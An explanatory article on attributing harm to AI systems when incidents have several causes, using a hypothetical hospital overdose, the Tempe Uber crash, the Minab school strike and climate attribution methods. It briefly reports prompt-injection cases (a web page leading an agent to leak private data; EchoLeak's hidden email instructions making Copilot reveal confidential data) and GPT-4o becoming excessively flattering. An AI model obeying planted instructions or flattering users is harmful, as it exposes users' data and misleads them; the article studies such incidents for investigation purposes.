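# Attributing harm to an AI system when an incident has several causes

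## What it means for an AI system to have caused part of a harm

Attributing harm to an AI system means estimating what the system contributed to a harmful event that also had other causes. There are nearly always other causes, because people choose the system, set it up, prompt it and act on its output, and other software feeds it data or fails to catch its mistakes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance in a web browser) that sends a user's private information to a stranger. The developer had not filtered the agent's inputs well enough, and someone had planted malicious text on a web page that the agent read. If either problem had been absent, the information would probably have stayed private, so it would be odd to call just one of them *the* cause.

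An engineer deciding what to fix and a court deciding who owes compensation both want to know what the AI system contributed to the harm. But they need different answers, and people can easily assume that answering one question settles the other.

### What counts as an AI incident

The usual starting point is a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" results in harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition connects the AI system to the harm with a single phrase, "directly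 or indirectly leads to".

The definition sets no minimum for how much the AI system must have contributed to the harm. Harm from the system's development or ordinary use counts, even if the system did not malfunction. So does harm from misuse, deliberate or not, and from the interaction of two AI systems. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) builds a reporting form on this definition. Anyone who files a report must state how the system relates to the incident by ticking every option that applies. One option is "contributing factor", for a system that played only a supportive or secondary role. Another covers overreliance, with the example of a physician who accepts a wrong treatment that an AI diagnosis tool suggested. Apart from distinguishing a primary from a secondary role, the form has no field for how much the AI system contributed.

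The EU's AI Act also uses "leads to" in its definition of a serious incident, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) offers a test for it. A malfunction or other incident counts as a cause if its absence would have prevented the harm "in its concrete form", or would probably have done so. Secondary effects count too, as when a tool misreads a medical image and the physician then makes the wrong diagnosis. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the editors of that public archive a similar test. Editors should exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened "in substantially the same way" without the system's action, output or omission. For example, if a company's AI programme leaks employee data through ordinary access controls, that is a data breach but not an AI incident. Atherton and McGregor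 also warn editors that an "implicated" system need not be the sole or dominant cause.

These tests do not all cover the same events. The Commission would leave out incidents that come from wrong and unexpected use by the system's users, whereas the OECD definition covers use outside the intended purpose. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has a narrower definition, given in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. It requires a harm that "can be directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system. CSET's annotators are then instructed, also on the database's site, to consider whether the harm might not have occurred if the technology had acted differently. This differs subtly from asking what would have happened without the technology. The baseline is the situation without the suspected cause, which an investigator compares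 with what actually happened. If an AI tool suggests a wrong dose, a baseline in which the tool suggests the right dose may give a different answer from one in which there is no tool and a tired doctor types in the dose by hand.

### But-for causes, and where the test breaks down

The tests above are versions of an old legal test, the but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a credit-scoring system wrongly flags an applicant as unreliable, and a bank that would otherwise have lent to her turns her down. The flag is a but-for cause of the refusal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant test for factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. It is appealing because it isolates whether somebody's action made a difference to the outcome.

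"Contributing cause" is a wider term that covers any factor that helped cause the harm, whether or not it was enough on its own. If an ambulance is already stuck in a traffic jam and an AI traffic-management system makes the jam worse by routing cars badly, the system is a contributing cause of the ambulance's delay, even though the delay might have been just as harmful without it. Most problems with the but-for test come from contributing causes that fail it.

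Causes most plainly fail the but-for test under overdetermination, where two or more factors were each enough for the harm, so removing any one of them would not have prevented it. For example, suppose a CV-screening system and a human recruiter independently reject the same applicant at the same moment, and either rejection would have ended her application. The but-for test counts neither as a cause. In a mixed case, a bank refuses a loan whenever at least two of its three scoring models reject the application, and all three do. No single model was necessary or sufficient for the refusal, but it would be perverse to conclude that the models had nothing to do with it.

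Pre-emption is a different problem, in which one factor produces the harm before another factor can. Say an AI agent deletes a company's database at noon, an hour before a faulty maintenance script would have deleted it. The database would have been lost without the agent, but the agent still destroyed it. Philosophers usually illustrate this with Suzy and Billy, two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. A factor can therefore *produce* a harm that does not *depend* on it, and *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing harms in systems made up of several AI agents, bases its test on that distinction. Formal theories of "actual causality" extend the but-for test to cover pre-emption and overdetermination, and *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) applies one to computer-controlled physical systems.

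A simpler solution is to describe the harm more precisely. Without the agent, the deletion *at noon* would not have happened, even though a deletion at one o'clock would have. The Commission's phrase "in its concrete form" suggests this approach. But the philosopher David Lewis, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces, declined to adopt it as a general policy because it counts too many things as causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would count as a cause of his death because it affected when and how he died. Atherton and McGregor's "substantially the same way" is looser and probably safer, though the editor must still judge whether an hour is a substantial difference.

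Causation by omission means that a harm happened because something else did not. In this sense, an AI fraud-detection system that fails to flag a run of suspicious transfers is a cause of the customer's loss. But countless other things that would have prevented the loss also did not happen. In a standard example, a gardener fails to water someone's flowers and the flowers die. They would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but hardly anyone would call her inaction a cause. The difference seems to be that watering the flowers was the gardener's job. The OECD form similarly limits its "failure to act" option to problems that the AI system was "expected to handle". So a finding that an AI system caused harm by omission depends on a view about what the system was for.

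### A hospital overdose

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI tool that proposes drug doses. The tool proposes ten times the right dose for a patient. A pharmacist on a short-staffed shift checks the order and approves it. The hospital's dose alarm should sound for a dose that large, but after a software update it doesn't. The patient suffers a serious overdose.

All three failures were necessary, because the overdose would not have happened if the tool had made a correct proposal, the pharmacist had rejected the incorrect one, or the alarm had worked. In law this is the ordinary multiple-cause case, in which each factor is necessary and only all of them together are sufficient. Each failure passes the but-for test, which gives only a yes or no answer and so cannot assign the tool a third of the causation. In percentages, each failure would be "100%" a cause of the overdose, which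 is why some methods of dividing a harm produce shares that add up to more than 100%.

The alarm's silence is an omission. The update that caused the silence is an example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on law calls double prevention, because it prevented something that would have prevented the harm. Holding back a lifeguard while someone drowns is another example. An investigator who lists only the things that actively helped deliver the dose to the patient would miss both the silence and the update.

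The events of this one night don't show whether short staffing was a but-for cause of the harm. The pharmacist's approval was necessary, but a pharmacist on a fully staffed night might also have approved the dose. Determining the effect of short staffing requires evidence from more than one night.

### One overdose and many

"The tool's proposal caused this overdose" is a claim about a single event, while "the tool causes overdoses" is about what happens across many orders. Philosophers call these token and type causation, and neither implies the other. A tumour-detection system that catches more tumours than radiologists do will still miss a few that a radiologist would have caught. The system caused harm to those patients, even though it prevented harm overall. Similarly, a tool that makes overdoses more common may have played no part in a particular overdose.

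Chance also complicates claims about what caused a single event. Lewis imagined a bomb that goes off if a Geiger counter next to a radioactive source registers enough clicks within ten minutes. Somebody turns a dial that makes an explosion more likely, and the bomb explodes. It could have exploded even if nobody had turned the dial, though that would have been very unlikely. Turning the dial still seems clearly to be a cause. Lewis therefore widened his definition so that an event can be a cause if the chance of the effect would have been much lower without it. Many AI systems can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and people certainly do, so investigators will often have to settle for claiming that the harm would have been much less likely without a particular event.

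Suppose the hospital also has figures for many orders, all placed while the alarm was off. These figures are also invented.

| Serious overdoses per 100,000 orders, alarm off | Normal staffing | Short staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI tool | 2 | 3 |
| With the AI tool | 4 | 12 |

Some overdoses happen with neither the tool nor short staffing, which nobody could have learned from the one night. Because the alarm was off throughout, the figures don't show how many overdoses a working alarm would have stopped.

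### Four questions that are easy to confuse

An investigator could now ask any of the following about the hospital's AI tool:

- Did it make a difference to this overdose?
- How much more likely did it make an overdose?
- How should one divide the harm among the tool and the other causes?
- Who should pay?

Whether the tool made a difference is a factual question about one night, and in this case it did. How much more likely it made an overdose depends on two probabilities: p1, the probability of the harm with the suspected cause present, and p0, the probability under the baseline. (Climate scientists combine the two into one figure, the attributable fraction.) The two answers can differ. The tumour-detection system, for example, lowers the overall risk but is still a but-for cause of some missed tumours. Courts consider both questions. According to the entry on causation in the law, one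 pattern in Anglo-American cases is that someone whose act did not raise the probability of a harm is not liable for it, even if the harm would not have happened without the act.

Dividing the harm among three causes, each of them necessary, requires a rule for assigning shares, and different rules give different shares. Facts about the night and rates from the table are not enough without such a rule. In some events there may be no sensible way to single out any one contribution. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Better record-keeping can help find a decisive step when there is one, but it does not help in these cases. The paper concludes that such a harm can be attributed only to the participating agents as a set.

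Who should pay depends even less directly on the causal facts, partly because the AI tool has no money. Payment could come from the developer, who built the system, the deployer, who put it into service (here the hospital), or the user, who operates or prompts it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes AI harms as a dense web of contributing factors, from which society and finally the legal system have to select those that carry legal responsibility. Causation only partly guides that selection. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study with mock jurors, causal contribution was one of four blame factors put to the participants. The others were whether a party contributed intentionally, whether it should have prevented the harm, and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. The pharmacist's approval was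 as necessary to the overdose as the tool's proposal, but how much blame she deserves depends a good deal on what a careful person could have done on that shift.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that responsibility "is not a pie", so holding one more person responsible does not make the others less responsible. That seems right if responsibility means having to answer for what happened. The developer's bad tool does not excuse the hospital for failing to check its alarm after an update. The argument works less well for compensation, because the patient's losses come to a fixed sum and the hospital does not have to pay any part that the developer pays.

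## Reconstructing the incident and mapping its causes

An investigator needs an account of what happened before she can answer any of these questions, and the evidence for it can disappear within weeks. AI companies delete logs on a schedule and retire old versions of their models. The hospital will want to repair its dose alarm the same morning, and the repair could erase the settings that kept the alarm silent.

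### Preserving the record

According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. If a hospital had such an agreement and kept no logs of its own, nobody could later check what the dosing tool had received or proposed.

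The investigator should first get the developer and the deployer to suspend automatic deletion. She then copies the logs and computes a digital fingerprint of each copy so that any later change can be detected. *AUDITA* builds similar protection into the log itself. She asks the developer to keep the exact version of the model available, because she will need it to re-run the order. She also copies the alarm's configuration before anyone repairs it, and interviews the pharmacist before the pharmacist has heard other people's theories.

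The table below adapts the list of records that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping. Their list focuses on the AI agent, so the last row adds records of people's actions.

| Record | What it can establish | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including its standing instructions | Whether the model had the right information | Whether the patient's weight reached the tool in the right unit |
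| The model's outputs, and its written reasoning if it produces any | What the model proposed, with clues to why | Whether the tenfold error was already in the proposal |
| Logs of the software around the model | Whether other code altered an input or output | Whether the ordering screen moved a decimal point |
| Tool calls, permissions and errors | What the system read or changed elsewhere | Which patient record the tool opened |
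| Model version, settings and random seed | Whether a later test uses the same system | Whether a re-run of the order means anything |
| Change logs | Whether a recent change introduced the fault | When the update silenced the alarm |
| Human actions | What people saw, did and had time for | What the pharmacist's screen displayed, and for how long |

Some of these records prove less than they seem to. A time stamp on the pharmacist's approval shows that she approved the order, but not that she read it. A model's written reasoning can contain a false assumption that explains the error, but Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always reflect how the model produced the output.

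Logs of the software around the model are easy to neglect, but they can change the conclusion about what caused the harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works, along with practitioners' reports and benchmark records, on AI agents that write software, and found that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. If the dosing model proposed the right dose and the ordering screen multiplied it by ten, the model is not a but-for cause of the overdose. Whether "the AI system" is a but-for cause depends on whether the investigator counts the screen as part of it, which she should decide before looking at the logs.

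### A checklist of causes for AI agents

Records are more useful to an investigator who has some hypotheses to test. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for generating hypotheses about incidents involving AI agents, partly modelled on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Aviation investigators use HFACS to sort causes into levels, from a pilot's unsafe act up to the organisation's processes. The framework for AI agents has three categories: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

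System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next.

- Training and feedback data can be false, unrepresentative or deliberately poisoned. Users may also reward agreeable answers over correct ones.
- Learning methods are the techniques that developers use to adjust a model. Further training on a narrow task, for instance, can make a model lose something it had learned earlier.
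- The system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
- Scaffolding is the code that assembles the model's inputs, checks its outputs and connects it to tools. A scanner that should catch malicious instructions might miss some.

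Contextual factors belong to the particular task or setting. The task may be vague, have too little time or money allotted to it, or conflict with other instructions. Tools may be unavailable, faulty, insecure or more powerful than the task needs. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders but gives generic advice when it reaches a limit on lookups. The information the system receives may also be missing, unclear or hostile, as with the malicious web page in their privacy example.

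Cognitive errors are visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, sorted by the step at which they occur. Suppose an agent has to add payments to a website. It makes an observation error if it overlooks code that already does part of the job, and an understanding error if it doesn't realise that a subscription means charging the customer every month. It makes a decision error if it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists, and an execution error if it leaves out the code that handles failed payments. Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind.

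Of the categories, cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but system and contextual factors produce them. If the dosing tool read a weight in pounds as kilograms because the hospital's database had no field for units, the missing field contributed to the harm by causing the misreading. Anyone who later gives each of them a share of the harm risks counting the same contribution twice.

Even with full access, the checklist may not lead to one cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had complete records of its own work but concluded only that several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have combined to cause the problem. Outsiders usually know much less. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions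 could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Public information suggests a plausible factor in each category but does not show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request or recognised it as suspect and complied anyway. Those two errors might need different repairs.

The framework therefore produces a list of candidate factors but doesn't show how much each one contributed. Ezell and colleagues also don't test whether two investigators with the same logs would choose the same factors.

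### From a timeline to a causal map

Accident investigators usually start with a timeline when turning a list of candidate causes into a causal map. In one common layout, each person or machine has its own row and time runs from left to right, so gaps and overlaps are easy to see. Investigators need to check the clocks first, because a two-minute difference between the alarm server and the pharmacy computer could reverse the apparent order of two events. A timeline shows only sequence, so the fact that the software update came before the overdose doesn't establish that it contributed.

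A fault tree adds logic. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the harm at the top and works downwards, joining causes with AND where all of them are needed and with OR where any one is enough. In the hospital, "overdose" sits above an AND joining a wrong order, the pharmacist's approval and the silent alarm. Below "wrong order" comes an OR, because either the tool or a tired doctor could have produced one. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the three failures under the AND, the probability of the overdose is

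P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*).

Analysts often estimate the probability of three failures occurring together by multiplying their separate rates, which is right only if the failures are independent. Short staffing could easily make both a careless approval and an untested alarm more likely, and then the estimate would be too low.

Peter Ladkin and colleagues at Bielefeld University developed Why-Because Analysis in the 1990s. It is the method closest to the concerns of attribution because it applies a but-for test to every link. The analyst starts from the harm and lists the events and conditions that seem to have led directly to it. For each one, she asks whether the harm would still have happened without it, with everything else as close as possible to what occurred. If so, she deletes the link. She then asks whether the remaining causes are together enough to produce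 the harm. If they aren't, something is missing from the map. She then applies both tests to the causes of each cause, and continues until the evidence runs out or the next cause lies outside the scope of the investigation.

Applied to the hospital case, the but-for test gives these results:

| Effect | Suspected cause | Would the effect have happened anyway? | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
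| Overdose | Pharmacist approves the order | No | Approval log |
| Overdose | Alarm stays silent | No, assuming staff would have acted on it | Alarm log, and responses to earlier alarms |
| Approval of a wrong dose | Tool proposes ten times the right dose | No | Tool's output log |
| Alarm stays silent | Software update | No | A test of the alarm with and without the update |
| Alarm stays silent | Nobody tests the alarm after the update | Probably not | Test procedures and usual repair times |
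| Approval of a wrong dose | Short staffing | Unknown | Many comparable orders |

The tool's proposal and the pharmacist's approval belong on one branch, since she could not have approved a wrong dose that nobody had proposed. The alarm belongs on a separate branch. These causes fail the sufficiency test because a wrong proposal, an approval and a silent alarm are not enough to get a drug into a patient. A nurse or a pump also had to deliver the dose, and nobody at the bedside questioned it. That may be an ordinary background condition, but the investigator should find out whether nurses there normally check doses. The link to short staffing stays on the map as a dotted line. The method also shares the but-for test's problem with overdetermination, so an analyst who applies it mechanically may delete real causes from the map.

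The other two methods cover causes further up the organisation. An AcciMap, which the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, arranges causes in horizontal levels. Government is at the top, followed by regulators, company management and local supervisors, with the events and equipment at the bottom. For the hospital, the upper levels might include whoever approved the tool for clinical use and whoever set the pharmacy's budget. Arrows link the levels, but analysts usually draw them by judgment, without a strict test for each one.

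Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the idea that an accident is basically a chain of failures. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when a system fails to enforce the limits that keep it safe, which can happen even if every component works as its designers specified. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the corresponding method of investigation. The analyst

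1. defines the system, the loss, the hazard and the safety limits that someone should have enforced;
2. draws the control structure, meaning who or what controls whom, and what feedback comes back;
3. asks of each controller what it should have done, what it did, and why that made sense at the time;
4. looks for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or a gradual loosening of standards;
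5. recommends changes and a way to check that they work.

In the hospital, the pharmacist may have approved orders quickly because she believed the alarm would stop any gross error. If so, the update that disabled the alarm also made her check less adequate than she had reason to think, and a map with two independent branches would not show this.

Why-Because Analysis seems the better starting point for attribution because the analyst states which counterfactual supports each causal link. CAST is better at explaining why people and software behaved as they did, and probably at finding fixes.

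### What disaster forensics adds

Disaster researchers tend to trace causes further back than accident investigators do. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed, by most estimates, more than 100,000 people. A much stronger one in Chile the next month killed around 500, so the strength of the earthquakes doesn't explain the difference in deaths.

FORIN (Forensic Investigations of Disasters) is a method for explaining such differences. It comes from Integrated Research on Disaster Risk, an international scientific programme, and Anthony Oliver-Smith and colleagues published its main guide in 2016. Investigators start with the hazard, such as an earthquake or flood, then examine exposure (who and what was in the way) and vulnerability (why they were so easily harmed). They then trace both back to the decisions that created them, for instance about land use, building codes,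 public spending or who could afford to live where. Researchers can trace the history of one place, build scenarios of a future disaster, compare similar events with different losses, or pool many existing studies.

In the hospital, the hazard is a wrong dose. Exposure depends on which wards use the tool and for which drugs. Vulnerability covers how frail the patients are, how thinly staffed the pharmacy is, and whether the alarm works. The decisions to buy the tool, to cut pharmacy shifts and to install updates without testing them contributed to these conditions.

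Comparing cases is probably FORIN's most useful addition to an AI investigation. If ten hospitals use the same tool and all the overdoses happen in two of them, the tool may well be a but-for cause of every overdose, but something else has to explain the difference between hospitals. Investigators can't find this by studying a single night. The method's weakness is that distant causes are hard to test. An investigator can say fairly confidently what would have happened if the alarm had sounded, but can hardly say what would have happened if the hospital's budget had been different ten years earlier.

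### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) remains one of the fullest public reconstructions of a death involving an automated system.

Investigators used the car's recorded data to reconstruct the last few seconds in detail. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the earlier tracking data that could have helped predict her path. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature that Uber had added to avoid braking for false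 alarms delayed its response by a second. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during self-driving. In most of Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision, and in the rest it greatly reduced the impact speed.

A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. In its 2019 report, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. The board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture at Uber. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient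 oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

The report roughly ranks the causes by labelling them "probable cause" or "contributing factor", but it gives no percentages for how much each contributed. The software's failure to recognise a pedestrian appears in the formal statement of causes only indirectly, through Uber's risk assessment. Someone who read only that statement could conclude that the automated system had played a small part. But the reconstruction suggests that a system able to recognise a person with a bicycle, or one that left Volvo's braking on, would very probably have saved the pedestrian.

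### The Minab school strike

Investigators had the data in Tempe and published their findings, but neither the underlying records nor the official findings are public for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. At least one US missile hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other reports give different totals. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a software platform that helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar, imagery, communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, finds the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposes how to strike it.

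Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, which still listed the building as a naval facility. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the entry. An optional check of the underlying intelligence might have caught the mistake, but it is unclear whether anyone requested one.

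Accounts differ on AI's role. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the people compiling target lists. They said the compound was probably on a list the US had built over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find moving or unidentified targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reported that a chatbot such as Claude, which was part of Maven, had apparently not played a decisive role in choosing the target. By September, reports about an unreleased Pentagon inquiry gave AI a larger role. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) listed reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause, alongside outdated intelligence and satellite images. Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* relayed a Bloomberg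 investigation that added a rushed targeting process and deep cuts to the teams responsible for protecting civilians. Outlook India also reported that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The official findings have been slow to appear. In early July, the Associated Press (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days. Later that month, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported that lawmakers were demanding the Pentagon's findings, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had put off a separate review of the intelligence. The Pentagon had still not published its findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

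The press reports and Palantir's denial are easier to reconcile than they look, because "AI contributed" could mean several things:

- Maven picked out the school as a new target.
- Maven passed on an outdated entry that people had written years before.
- The speed of AI-assisted planning left reviewers too little time.
- Reviewers checked less carefully because they trusted the system.

Palantir could be right that its software had no fault even if one of the last three is true. Under the OECD's definition, an AI system can lead to harm without malfunctioning.

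The conclusion also depends on the choice of baseline. If planners without Maven had worked from the same list, they might have struck the same building, though perhaps later in a slower campaign and after more checking. Albergotti uses a baseline in which the military relies more on AI, and suggests that a closer automated look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. The most useful records for settling the matter would be the history of the target's database entry, the time reviewers spent on it, and the log of what Maven displayed to them.

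A FORIN study would also examine why the school was so exposed, including the staffing cuts and the replacement of a target database from the 1980s. The Decoder describes that replacement as years behind schedule. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, a repost that draws on ProPublica's reporting, says the cuts reduced the civilian-harm team at US Central Command from ten people to one. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021 that killed at least 42 and 10 people. The comparison gives some support to the view that causes older than Maven contributed, but it can't show that Maven added nothing.

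### How reconstructions go wrong

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975, when readers rated a historical outcome as more likely if they had learned that it happened. The bias also affects professional judgment. Robert Caplan and colleagues (1991) gave 112 anaesthesiologists case histories in two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one. It would be fairer to judge the hospital's pharmacist by mixing her order into a batch of ordinary ones, giving the batch to other pharmacists under similar time pressure, and counting how many catch the error.

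Investigators also tend to stop tracing causes at the nearest human, because a person's mistake is usually close to the harm and easy to describe, and retraining or dismissing someone looks like a remedy. In Tempe, the operator was the only person to face criminal charges, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The opposite error is to stop at the nearest machine. In the OECD's incident monitor, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (April 2026) classified Maven as having "directly contributed" to a lethal strike, although the official findings had not been published. AI generated the entry's summary, and the monitor carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views.

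Missing logs may make attribution impossible. After a man died in the American strikes of February 2024 in Iraq and Syria, the US military told Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, that it could not tell whether particular strikes had relied on machine learning. If nobody recorded whether the AI system was involved, there is little point in asking how much it contributed. An investigator also should not take a missing record as evidence that the system played no part.

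Two analysts may map the causes differently even with a complete file. In 2010 Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock tested a version of HFACS that the Australian Defence Force had adapted. They found it unreliable, because analysts too often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier classifications of the same incidents. Jonas Lundberg and colleagues (2009) compared eight investigation manuals and concluded that a manual's model of accidents affects what investigators look for and therefore what they find. In a small example from the Minab coverage, Outlook India named old intelligence and old images in its headline. A day later, IBTimes UK ran the headline *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), although the article's summary also listed outdated intelligence and reduced staffing. Both articles described the same unreleased inquiry. An obvious precaution is to have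 two analysts map the causes separately and to publish the links on which they disagree.

### Whether to put percentages on the map

Leveson and others in systems safety would object to turning any of these maps into percentages. A harm is hard to split among failures that were all necessary, and the numbers depend on how finely the analyst divides the events. In the hospital case, the analyst could count the alarm failure as one cause or as three (a faulty update, a missing test and a silent alarm). If each cause on the map gets an equal share, counting three gives the alarm a larger share of the same incident. Percentages can also misdirect repairs. A hospital that attributes 60% of the harm to the pharmacist may retrain its pharmacists and leave the alarm untested, even though fixing the alarm alone would have prevented the overdose.

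Courts and insurers can reply that they have to divide a fixed sum of money, and that if investigators refuse to give any figure, somebody else will, probably with less evidence. This seems right, but it doesn't justify percentages that come from counting the boxes on a causal map, because the map doesn't supply a rule for assigning shares.

US law separates investigating a transport accident from deciding who is liable for it. The National Transportation Safety Board's reports, including its findings on probable cause, are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, but its investigators' factual reports can be. The parties to a lawsuit can therefore use the same recorded facts and argue separately about who owes what. The same separation would suit AI incidents well, provided that the facts have been published.

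## How climate scientists attribute a single extreme event

A causal map shows which factors mattered in an incident but doesn't measure how much each one contributed. Climate scientists have been estimating the human contribution to single heatwaves, floods and storms since 2004. They can't re-run the Earth's weather, and every extreme event has natural causes as well as any human ones, so they simulate the climate with and without human influence and compare how likely the event is in each version. The same calculation works for AI systems wherever someone can estimate those two probabilities.

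### From the Thames floods to the 2003 heatwave

In January 2003, floodwater from the River Thames was about 30 centimetres from the kitchen door of Myles Allen, a climate scientist in Oxford. Tandon (2024), in *Q&A*, quotes his account from the time. A representative of the Met Office, the UK's weather service, had just said on the radio that global warming might make such floods more frequent, but that it was impossible to attribute this one to past emissions. Allen wondered whether it was impossible in principle or only with the science of the day. He had a practical reason for asking. In *Liability for climate change*, Allen (2003) asked whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate.

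The summer of 2003 was the hottest on record in central and western Europe, and the heat killed tens of thousands of people. *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (Stott, Stone and Allen, 2004) was the first formal attribution study of a single event. Stott and his colleagues asked how much human activity had raised the risk of such a heatwave. They considered it "ill-posed" to ask whether emissions had caused the heatwave in a simple deterministic sense, because almost any such heatwave might have happened by chance in an unmodified climate.

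Climate scientists studying the 2003 European heatwave first had to decide what counted as a comparable event. They chose any summer in which the average temperature over a large part of continental Europe and the Mediterranean was more than 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average. Only the summer of 2003 had exceeded this threshold since records began in 1851. They then used a climate model to estimate the chance of exceeding it, first with human influence on the climate and then with only natural influences such as volcanoes and changes in the sun.

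Those two chances are p1 (with human influence) and p0 (the baseline, without it). Two figures follow from them:

- risk ratio = p1/p0
- attributable fraction = 1 − p0/p1

The risk ratio is how many times more likely the cause made the event. The attributable fraction is the share of the event's present probability that would disappear without the cause. A risk ratio of 2 gives an attributable fraction of 0.5, a ratio of 4 gives 0.75, and a ratio of 10 gives 0.9. Above that, the fraction changes little, so a large uncertainty in the risk ratio can be a small one in the attributable fraction. For example, risk ratios from 20 to 200 give fractions from 0.95 to 0.995.

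Stott and his co-authors concluded with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk. The IPCC (2007), the UN's panel on climate science, reported their best estimate as an attributable fraction of 0.75, or a fourfold increase in risk. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* puts the risk ratio between 2 and 10.

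The IPCC noted limits to the study, which averaged temperatures over a whole summer and much of a continent rather than examining a week of dangerous heat in one city. The study also assumed that warming had raised summer temperatures without making them more variable. If they had become more variable too, that would also have made very hot summers more common.

Pall, Aina and colleagues (2011), in *Anthropogenic Greenhouse Gas Contribution to Flood Risk in England and Wales*, later made the kind of estimate Allen had wanted, though for the floods of autumn 2000. In nine out of ten cases, their model results showed that emissions increased the risk by more than 20%, and in two out of three by more than 90%. The attributable fraction was therefore very probably above 0.17 and more likely than not above 0.47. The results supported the conclusion that emissions had contributed to the risk, but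 left the size of the contribution quite uncertain.

### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

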